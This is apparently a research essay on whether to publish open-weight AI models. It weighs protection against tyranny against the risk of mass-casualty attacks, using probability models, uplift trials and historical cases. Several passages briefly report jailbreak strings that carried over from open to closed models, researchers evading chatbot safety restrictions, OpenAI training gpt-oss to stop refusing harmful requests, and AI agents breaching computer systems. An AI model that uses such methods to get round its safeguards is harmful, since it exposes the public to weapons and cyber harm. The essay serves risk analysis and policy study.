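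Legal limits on governments address tyranny more directly than any of these. Legislators could prohibit the mass analysis of citizens' data, or require court approval for domestic uses of military AI. Howard likewise wants governments to regulate dangerous uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Unlike open weights, such laws would protect people who never use AI. But the laws fail if a ruler controls the courts, and by then it may be too late to begin publishing models, so some people will want open weights as insurance even where the laws are good.

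Public ownership could make companies less dominant. Konwinski proposes a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers toward ideas the laboratories had overlooked. A commons run by one government would give that government another powerful model, so the commons' independence would depend on who paid for it and who could dismiss its directors.

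Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar proposal and argue that society does not have to choose between unsafe AI and concentrated power. They want permanently funded public-interest institutions that would do frontier research, train policymakers and share knowledge without always releasing weights. Trusted researchers could examine the inside of closed models under rules that the laboratories did not write. Their example is nuclear weapons. Independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge government policy, but publishing every detail of bomb design would not have helped society.

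Asawa and Gonzalez are right that governments have more than two options, and their plan would do a great deal for transparency but much less for independence. Letting an expert inspect a model in California does not give a dissident in Iran a private assistant, and a hostile government could close the institution or replace its staff. Asawa and Gonzalez also acknowledge that today's frontier laboratories arguably began with similar public aims, before the cost of research led them to seek private investment. They hope permanent backing from several kinds of funder would prevent a repeat, but they leave the design of the institutions to later discussions.

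Restricting open weights might push people toward less visible systems. Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and foreign providers if governments restrict access without offering an alternative. He cites an American case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both suggest that people evade controls, but neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

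Gomes would allow wide distribution of models but put controls in the chips that run them, and several parties would have to approve any shutdown. He warns that a government could abuse such controls to suppress research or computing it found inconvenient. Controls that could stop a terrorist from running a model could also stop a dissident, who would then lose the independence that open weights were supposed to provide.

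## Harms that need one actor and benefits that need many

A terrorist might be able to use a released model to carry out an attack alone, while a dissident with the same model usually needs thousands of other people to act too. If so, every additional copy makes an attack a little more likely, but extra copies help the resistance only until enough people have one.

Economists study a similar difference among public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. They had usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, and the amount of a best-shot good equals the largest.

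His example of a weakest-link good was Anarchia, a circular island where each landowner builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The version in *flooding and weak link game* (2012) has four owners, and the whole island floods if one of them builds a low dyke. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. A wall is a summation good if its strength depends on the builders' combined work, and a weakest-link good if attackers climb over the lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good.

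Safety from a catastrophic weapon, like the safety dykes provide, depends on the weakest link. If a million people can make a pandemic virus, one of them can release it even if the other 999,999 hold back. Resistance to tyranny is often closer to summation. In a strike, for example, each person who joins adds pressure, although the government may not give way until the strike reaches a certain size.

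Varian showed that reliability tends to rise with group size when it depends on everyone's combined effort, and to fall when it depends on whoever does the least. A larger group is more likely to include someone very willing to do the work, and also someone who finds it so burdensome that they do very little.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest-link goods. He argued that people neglect them less than other public goods because a neighbour's high dyke cannot make up for an islander's own low one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. However, everybody on Anarchia wants to stay dry. The result therefore offers some hope about careless laboratories, whose staff would also suffer in a pandemic, but very little about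 the apocalyptic residual, who would want the disaster.

### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose that N people hold a dangerous capability, that each has a probability p of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the results are:

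| Holders | One year | Ten years | One year, if police stop nine attempts in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Stopping nine attempts in ten lowers the yearly risk posed by a million holders from 63 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Over ten years, though, the cumulative risk is again 63 per cent. Policing this effective would therefore give people more time, which helps if they use it to build other defences.

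The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. It is a chance per holder per year, whereas Bostrom's guess is about the share of people whom no punishment could deter. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a technological society might last. To estimate N, he searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had written at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that civilization would have a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending it. With 2,755 holders, the median would be 251 years.

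These figures come from a simple approximation in which the median survival time is about 0.7 / (N × p) years. Their accuracy depends on N and p, and nobody has measured p. Causing a pandemic also requires much more than the ability to publish on genetic techniques. Sotos was estimating how many people could use some future technique, so the absence of a catastrophe since 2015 is little evidence against his model.

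He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses to treat patients, especially those with cancer. To keep the risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent over ten years, each employee's yearly chance of causing one would have to be below one in a billion. He thinks human nature may make this impossible. Keeping AI models closed would not prevent such a catastrophe, because the employees would have gained the ability to cause it through their medical work.

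### What open weights change

The probability p combines several steps. A holder must want to attack, be capable of it, obtain the materials and avoid interception. Suppose, again only for illustration, that in a given year

- 1 holder in 10,000 wants to cause a pandemic
- 1 in 5 of those can do the scientific work
- 1 in 10 of those can get the materials
- 1 in 2 of those escapes the police

Multiplying these gives one in a million. A released model would mainly affect the second step. If it raised the share who can do the work from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5, p would quadruple, and the yearly risk from a million holders would rise from 63 to 98 per cent. If companies then screened DNA orders so well that only 1 in 100 got the materials, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, lower than before the release. Controlling materials could therefore outweigh a large gain in capability in biology. A cyberattack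 needs hardly any materials, so governments would have to rely on the other steps. Experiments on uplift are needed to measure the real gain in capability.

Open weights can also make interception harder, because no provider sees what people ask. They can even weaken the safeguards on closed models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used the weights of two open models to produce strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

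Seger and her co-authors thought that few people had the skill and computing power to misuse the best models, but that the number was growing. Using a model costs far less than making it. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents.

Analysts can count this growth as an increase in either N or p. Sotos includes in N only people who have everything they need for an attack, including a way to deliver the weapon. By his count, only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear weapons, even though bomb designs are fairly well known. A model that made more people capable would therefore raise N. If N instead includes everyone with a copy of the model, the same effect would raise p. Raising both for the same reason would count the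 danger twice.

### When attempts are not independent

One attack might inspire others. Bostrom expects that after a single attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would have the idea. Attacks would then come in clusters, and a forecast based on years with few attacks would be too low.

Holders' chances of success may also depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose a million people have a recipe for a pathogen, and there is only a 1 in 10 chance that it works for anyone. If it does work, each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it successfully in a given year. The average p is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attack is about 10 per cent instead of 63. If the recipe works, the world should expect about ten attacks that year, probably more than hospitals could manage at once. Giving the recipe to nine million more people would barely change the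 10 per cent, but it would make the outcome much worse if the recipe works.

Sotos writes that spreading p around a given average always shortens a civilization's expected survival. This is true when some holders are more dangerous than others, because one person who is certain to attack is enough to end it. But the claim is wrong when the uncertainty is about something all the holders share, as with the recipe.

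Defences can also link the outcomes of separate attempts. If a thousand copies of the same computer worm attack a network, they usually all fail or all succeed. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what would happen if AI made every attack different. If a network has n defences that each fail with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attackers gets through them all is 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ.

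Ten weak defences, each failing 43 per cent of the time, would hold the risk from five attackers to about 0.1 per cent. The network would need only 25 such defences to hold the risk from a million attackers to the same level. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure. Suppose a defence takes 20 tries on average to break, and each try carries a 5 per cent chance of detection. With fifteen such defences, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds, provided defenders repair the damage after every detection.

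This is encouraging for well-run networks, but only if the defences fail independently. If one administrator's password opens all 25, the network effectively has one defence. Countries have far fewer than 25 independent barriers against a new virus.

### How many people it takes to check a regime

Suppose a regime will back down if 10,000 people organise against it, a private model is the only thing they lack, and 2 per cent of the people who have one will take the risk. If 400,000 people have a model, about 8,000 will act and the regime will survive, but if 600,000 have one, about 12,000 will act and the regime will back down.

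In general, if each of N holders acts with probability a and success takes at least k people, the chance of success is the sum of C(N, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ⁱ from i = k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from N. For large groups, this chance rises sharply from almost zero to almost one near N = k / a, which is 500,000 holders in the example. Beyond that point, further copies barely raise the chance of success.

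Real people's decisions depend on one another. Many wait to see whether others will join, and a regime that arrests the first organisers can frighten the rest. If 3 per cent of holders are willing to act in a year when people are hopeful and 1 per cent in a year when they are frightened, success takes about 333,000 holders in the first case and a million in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, 400,000 holders would succeed half the time. Private models can help people to coordinate without being overheard, but they do not reduce the fear of prison.

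Free-riding is another problem. In Varian's summation model, whoever gains most relative to the burden of the work does all of it and the others do none, and the total is less than would be best for the group. Everyone would benefit from the fall of a dictator, but only the people who protest would risk arrest.

The threshold also depends on how much the regime needs its people. If machines did the jobs of strikers like those who defeated Kapp, the number of protesters required might exceed the population, in which case no number of private models would be enough.

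### Is there a best number of holders?

If the two examples are combined, the best number of holders is just above the threshold for toppling the regime, assuming that toppling it is worth the resulting risk of attack at all. With p at one in a million, 400,000 holders create a 33 per cent yearly risk of attack but are too few to resist successfully. A little over 500,000 are enough to topple the regime, and the risk is about 39 per cent. At 600,000 the risk is 45 per cent and resistance is no more effective.

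But the chance of at least one attack also levels off as the number of holders grows. Going from one million to two million holders raises it from 63 to 86 per cent, while going from five million to six million raises it by less than half a percentage point. If the first attack would end civilization, limiting the number of holders achieves little once millions of people have the capability, but if each attack would destroy one city, a limit remains useful because the expected damage keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of holders.

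A developer that publishes weights cannot limit the number of copies to 500,000. Seger and colleagues prefer staged release and access for selected researchers and auditors. These would let developers choose who the holders are, which matters as much as how many there are. If each of ten thousand vetted holders had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, together they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. But a government's background checks would probably exclude its own dissidents.

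Restrictions also slow some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare controlled access with broad release. Under controlled access, a fraction λ / (λ + ρ) of a determined adversary's long-run harm remains, where λ is the rate at which the adversary gets the capability anyway and ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future. If the adversary takes six months on average (λ = 2 a year) and ρ is 5 per cent a year, about 98 per cent of the harm remains. Withholding would then mostly delay defenders, and broad release does better in the model once λ passes a certain value.

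The conclusion can change if opportunists would do severe damage. A foreign intelligence service might steal a closed model, but a lone attacker might only use one that was free to download. According to the paper, enough opportunistic misuse, or a large enough penalty for being unable to undo a release, can make control better than release no matter how fast the determined adversary is.

### One optimistic developer

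A single developer can also decide for everyone whether a dangerous model becomes public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which several people could each take a step that affects everybody. Each wants the common good and judges independently whether the step would help. A harmful step will still be taken if just one of them is optimistic enough about it. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise from honest mistakes alone, without selfishness or any general bias.

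The formula for attacks also applies here, with p now standing for the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In their example, the true value of the step is −1 and people's estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

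In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia for hunting, and their descendants devastated farmland. Many others could have done the same. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to open weights. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked by the late 1970s, and each kept the secret. Then staff at the magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. The paper says it may be too soon to judge whether they were right.

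Suppose five companies each have a model that could help someone design a pathogen. After testing their models, four keep the weights closed, but the fifth publishes its weights because its tests looked reassuring. The other four have then only delayed public access to such a model.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should ask what it would mean if they alone were in favor, and demand stronger evidence before acting. They could also agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 had agreed on guidelines. National laws can help, but the same problem may then arise between countries, since the country with the most favorable view is the most likely to allow the step. China's draft export controls could stop some Chinese companies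 from publishing without affecting companies elsewhere.

The model fits AI companies imperfectly. A company that publishes to win customers may already know the risk, and asking it to think harder about the common good will not help. Companies also read many of the same evaluations, so their mistakes are probably related. One mistaken company among four careful ones is therefore less likely than the formula implies. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite error, because one pessimist could block a beneficial release.

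The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that people acting against the majority have often done great good, citing Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that a rule adding more would hold back progress. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may favor the dissenters. But the essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, and a good average record offers little reassurance when one mistake could kill billions.

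### Whistleblowers, defenders and coups

One person can sometimes do a great deal to check a government. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. Exposure is a best-shot good, meaning that one person's success is enough to provide it. If 500 people work on an illegal surveillance programme and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly will. If AI lets 20 people run it, the chance that any of them exposes it falls to 18 per cent.

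Open weights do not add insiders to the programme, though a private model could help a reporter read what an insider leaks. According to Hirshleifer, people also neglect best-shot goods the most, because everyone can hope that somebody else will take the risk. After a leak, enough people still have to act on it.

A successful defence may also need only one inventor. If one laboratory designs a vaccine, everyone can use the design. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. Sotos adds that defenders might then have to make and deliver billions of doses before the attack took hold.

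Defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models and find that increased investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. To see how this could happen, suppose attackers and defenders each have an independent probability q of finding any given software flaw. The chance that attackers find one that defenders have missed is q(1 − q), which is 9 per cent when q is 0.1, 25 per cent when q is 0.5, and 9 per cent again when q is 0.9. Better AI models for everyone would therefore increase the danger before reducing it.

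Some defenders would get through that dangerous period better than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag in cyberdefence, notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Some of these organisations may have been safe only because nobody had time to attack them, and AI agents could remove that constraint. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn argues that deciding which side the balance favours is probably less useful than pushing it toward defence.

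Central control is also vulnerable to a single bad actor, because a coup needs only one group to succeed. Suppose that five bodies control the most capable AI and that each has a 1 in 200 chance per year of using it to seize power. The risk that at least one does so is about 2.5 per cent in one year and 39 per cent over twenty. These figures are invented, but there is good reason to assume a much higher probability for controllers than for people able to release a plague, because far more people want power than want to cause a plague. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million would choose to do it. The danger grows when the incentives appeal to people with ordinary motives.

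*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not assume that either concentrated or widespread access is safe, and considers whether people can hold the controllers to account and contest their decisions. Adding controllers would create more possible plotters, but it would also give each plotter more rivals able to resist. If going from five controllers to ten cut each one's chance of success by more than half, the total risk of a coup would fall. Spreading the ability to make pathogens has no such benefit, because one group's ability to make a virus does not stop another group from releasing one.

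## How much open weights add to the risk of mass-casualty attacks

The pandemic example in the previous section assumed that a released model would quadruple the share of people able to do the scientific work, but that figure was invented. To get evidence, researchers have run experiments on uplift, which is how much more capable a person is of causing harm with an AI model than with the other tools available.

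### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines marginal risk as how much a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds none, while one that can work out why a user's experiment failed might add a great deal.

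How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on the baseline, meaning the help people could get without it. Suppose that 100 people who want a biological weapon ask a closed model for help. Its filters stop 80 of them, and the provider's staff notice another 10 and call the police, so 10 people get help undetected. If a developer then publishes an equally capable model, all 100 can get help, so the release adds 90 people. If somebody else had already published a similar model, the release would add almost nobody. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline.

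Closed models' safeguards sometimes fail. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers had evaded the safety restrictions of four chatbots, which then produced information that could help someone plan violence or attacks on economic institutions (Political Wire's *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S* (2026) quotes the story). A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test run by Tech Against Terrorism. The more easily attackers can get help from closed models, the less an open one adds to the risk. But these tests mainly measured whether models would answer, not whether the answers would have made an attack succeed. A closed model's provider may also notice the request afterwards and close the account.

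Looking only at marginal risk can hide a gradual increase in total risk. If each new open model made an attack 3 per cent more likely to succeed than the last, no single release would look alarming, but 24 releases would about double the chance of success. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

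### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

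Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

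AI looked more useful on other measures. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model combining all the tasks to estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

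The main result leaves open whether AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for the models of mid-2025.

The participants' accounts help explain why the effect was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often made mistakes in the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to recognise them. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more confident that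 it would have helped.

Other researchers test novices with computer-based tasks, which is cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience on coding and other computer tasks. A study like this can cover many areas of biology, but somebody who answers a virology question correctly may still not be able to keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues think strong scores on such tests may overestimate how much AI helps in a real laboratory.

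Their own trial differs from a real attack in ways that bias the result in both directions. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or hide what they were doing, so their tasks were easier than an attacker's would be. But they were novices working alone. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so a group that recruited some might gain more from AI than an undergraduate does. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the kind of attacker they have in mind before they begin, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time.

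### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and his co-authors at OpenAI tested the model in a different way, by trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

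OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The model soon refused almost none of them, and its other abilities remained intact. OpenAI then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser, and did not release the resulting model.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, and lower on the company's other biology tests. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points below o3 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, perhaps because the figure is for a different version of gpt-oss, but the two models are nearly equal by either figure.

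On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training, and that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

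OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. But its method was much more demanding than the usual check of whether a model refuses bad requests, which doesn't account for attackers training the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, which probably made rival open models look weaker than they were and gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger. They also admit that better tools or more training data might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. The tests measured what the model could answer and didn't examine what a person could do with the answers.

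### Newer open models

These results are now more than a year old. According to Zhang, an open-weight DeepSeek model from December 2025 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, during the laboratory trial, and participants could use it in the last weeks. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what novices could have done with open models by the beginning of 2026, but it is a poor guide to what they could do with current models.

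The developers of closed models have become less confident that their models are harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology too, they will have similar abilities by February 2027 and may have them already, unless their developers take steps to prevent it.

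Being unable to rule something out is weak evidence that it is true. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore get the same inconclusive result and make opposite decisions about publishing a model's weights.

The joint British and American results on Kimi K3's cyber skills are weak evidence of its skill in biology, because the lag differs between skills. To learn how much K3 adds to biological risk, evaluators would have to remove its safeguards, train it as Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss, and then give it to people working in a laboratory.

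The size of the largest open models may limit who can misuse them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Some of these researchers work at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so they have reason to emphasise this. But the researchers also point out that anyone who strips a model's safeguards can share the modified copy with many others. They want developers to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add protections after release.

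The baseline also includes hundreds of specialised AI tools that researchers have built for biology, for purposes such as predicting the structure of proteins. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent are fully open-source, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Closing the weights of every chatbot would leave all of these tools available, though many of them are of little use to someone without training.

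### Materials, production and delivery

A person who knows how to make a weapon still has to make it. Bajema and Zarka write in *Revolution or Evolution?* (2026) that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have relied heavily on human expertise and on physical materials and infrastructure. Attackers have to obtain a dangerous agent, produce enough of it, keep it effective, and spread it before they are caught or accidentally kill themselves.

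Aum Shinrikyo had more resources for biological attacks than almost any other terrorist group. It had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, and its own laboratories. A man with graduate training in virology ran its biological programme. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Investigators know of no deaths from these attempts. The anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in vaccines.

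The sect did better with chemistry, but its two best-known sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, together killed a little over 20 people, far fewer than it had hoped. In the subway attack, the sect used a crude method of release and impure sarin, which it had made in a hurry while expecting a police raid.

Aum failed despite having money, laboratories and trained staff, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that a chatbot would lead to mass killing. But some of its failures were mistakes that a model with an expert's knowledge might have caught, including the use of a harmless strain. Such a model would help less with haste, secrecy and fear of the police. The novice trial doesn't show which kind of failure matters more, because its organisers supplied the materials and nobody had to hide.

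The added risk depends on how many stages of an attack AI helps with. Suppose an attack has three stages (materials, production and delivery) and a group has a one in ten chance of getting through each. Its overall chance is then one in 1,000. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at the production stage only, the overall chance rises to 1.4 in 1,000. If AI has the same effect on all three stages, it rises to about 2.7 in 1,000.

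### Incompetent attackers and the rare success

Most people who have tried to kill with biological agents have been incompetent. The median death toll in Astral Codex Ten's review of non-state attacks was zero, and the best-known attacks killed few people or none. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody, though they may not have been trying to kill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, one of the deadliest bioterrorists on record was already an expert with access to anthrax, and would have needed little help from a chatbot.

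Some researchers think governments should therefore worry about other things. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues that alarming stories about technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that warnings of AI catastrophe are now having the same effect. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, extremists will probably use AI opportunistically, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses, and the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary."

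But one success could outweigh all the failures. If 99 attacks out of 100 kill nobody and the other kills 10 million people, the median death toll is zero but the average is 100,000. The historical record is also too short to rule out such an attack. Suppose that 30 groups have seriously tried to cause a pandemic and all have failed. If each had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that all 30 would fail. The record would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the chance is below one in ten, but it would do little to show whether the chance is one in 100 or one in a million.

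The risk of an attack without AI matters more than the exact size of the uplift. If there were ten serious attempts a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, and a model that made success 1.4 times as likely would add 40,000. If the chance per attempt were one in a million, the same model would add 40. Two people who agreed completely about the trial could therefore disagree about releasing the model because they had different estimates of that chance. A more precise trial would not settle their disagreement, because no trial measures how many people will seriously try or how likely they would be to succeed without AI.

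The past failures are also less informative if AI changes who can attempt an attack. Aum's record is evidence about groups that had to rely on their own members' knowledge. The most reassuring evidence would be later groups failing in the same way despite having capable models, but few groups have had such models for long.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to attack computer systems, and it still scored below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, so extra training in hacking hardly helped.

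Those limits did not last. According to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Those companies' leading models are closed, but by AISI's measurements, open models are only a few months behind in cyber skills. A 2025 finding that open weights added little cyber risk is therefore no longer very reassuring.

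Most cyberattacks kill nobody. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. A long outage is much more dangerous. When a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of people in Texas without power, many of them for days, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. A cyberattack that caused a similar outage in similar weather could kill as many.

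A cyberattack is likely to kill large numbers of people only if it cuts off something they need to survive, such as heating, clean water or hospital care, over a wide area and for longer than the backups last. An attack on an industrial plant could also kill people nearby by causing an explosion or a toxic release. Manual controls and safety devices that don't depend on software make both outcomes less likely. A model that is good at breaking into office networks therefore can't necessarily cause mass deaths, though it could still do enormous financial damage.

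### The first major attack

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what could have led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and sets out two hypothetical scenarios. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

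In an interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet this definition without hurting anyone. The threshold is also far below the one in the vulnerable world hypothesis, where devastation means the death of about 1.2 billion people. The first major AI-enabled attack could therefore happen soon but provide little evidence about whether civilization is in danger.

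Casper thinks a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is plausible, but it hardly helps to decide between open and closed models. The forecast excludes only well-safeguarded closed models, and if attackers succeeded with one, most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. A more useful forecast would give separate odds for open and closed models.

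*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a November report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines the growing risk that malicious non-state groups will acquire open-source AI, and why policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR had explained its reasons for the research in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). Diplomats had tended to discuss the spread of AI in terms of autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. UNIDIR wanted to study language models separately because spreading them takes a different mix of computing power, data, skill and money than spreading armed drones does.

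Terrorists are already using AI for more ordinary purposes. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses AI in combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer paper. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire people who understand terrorism.

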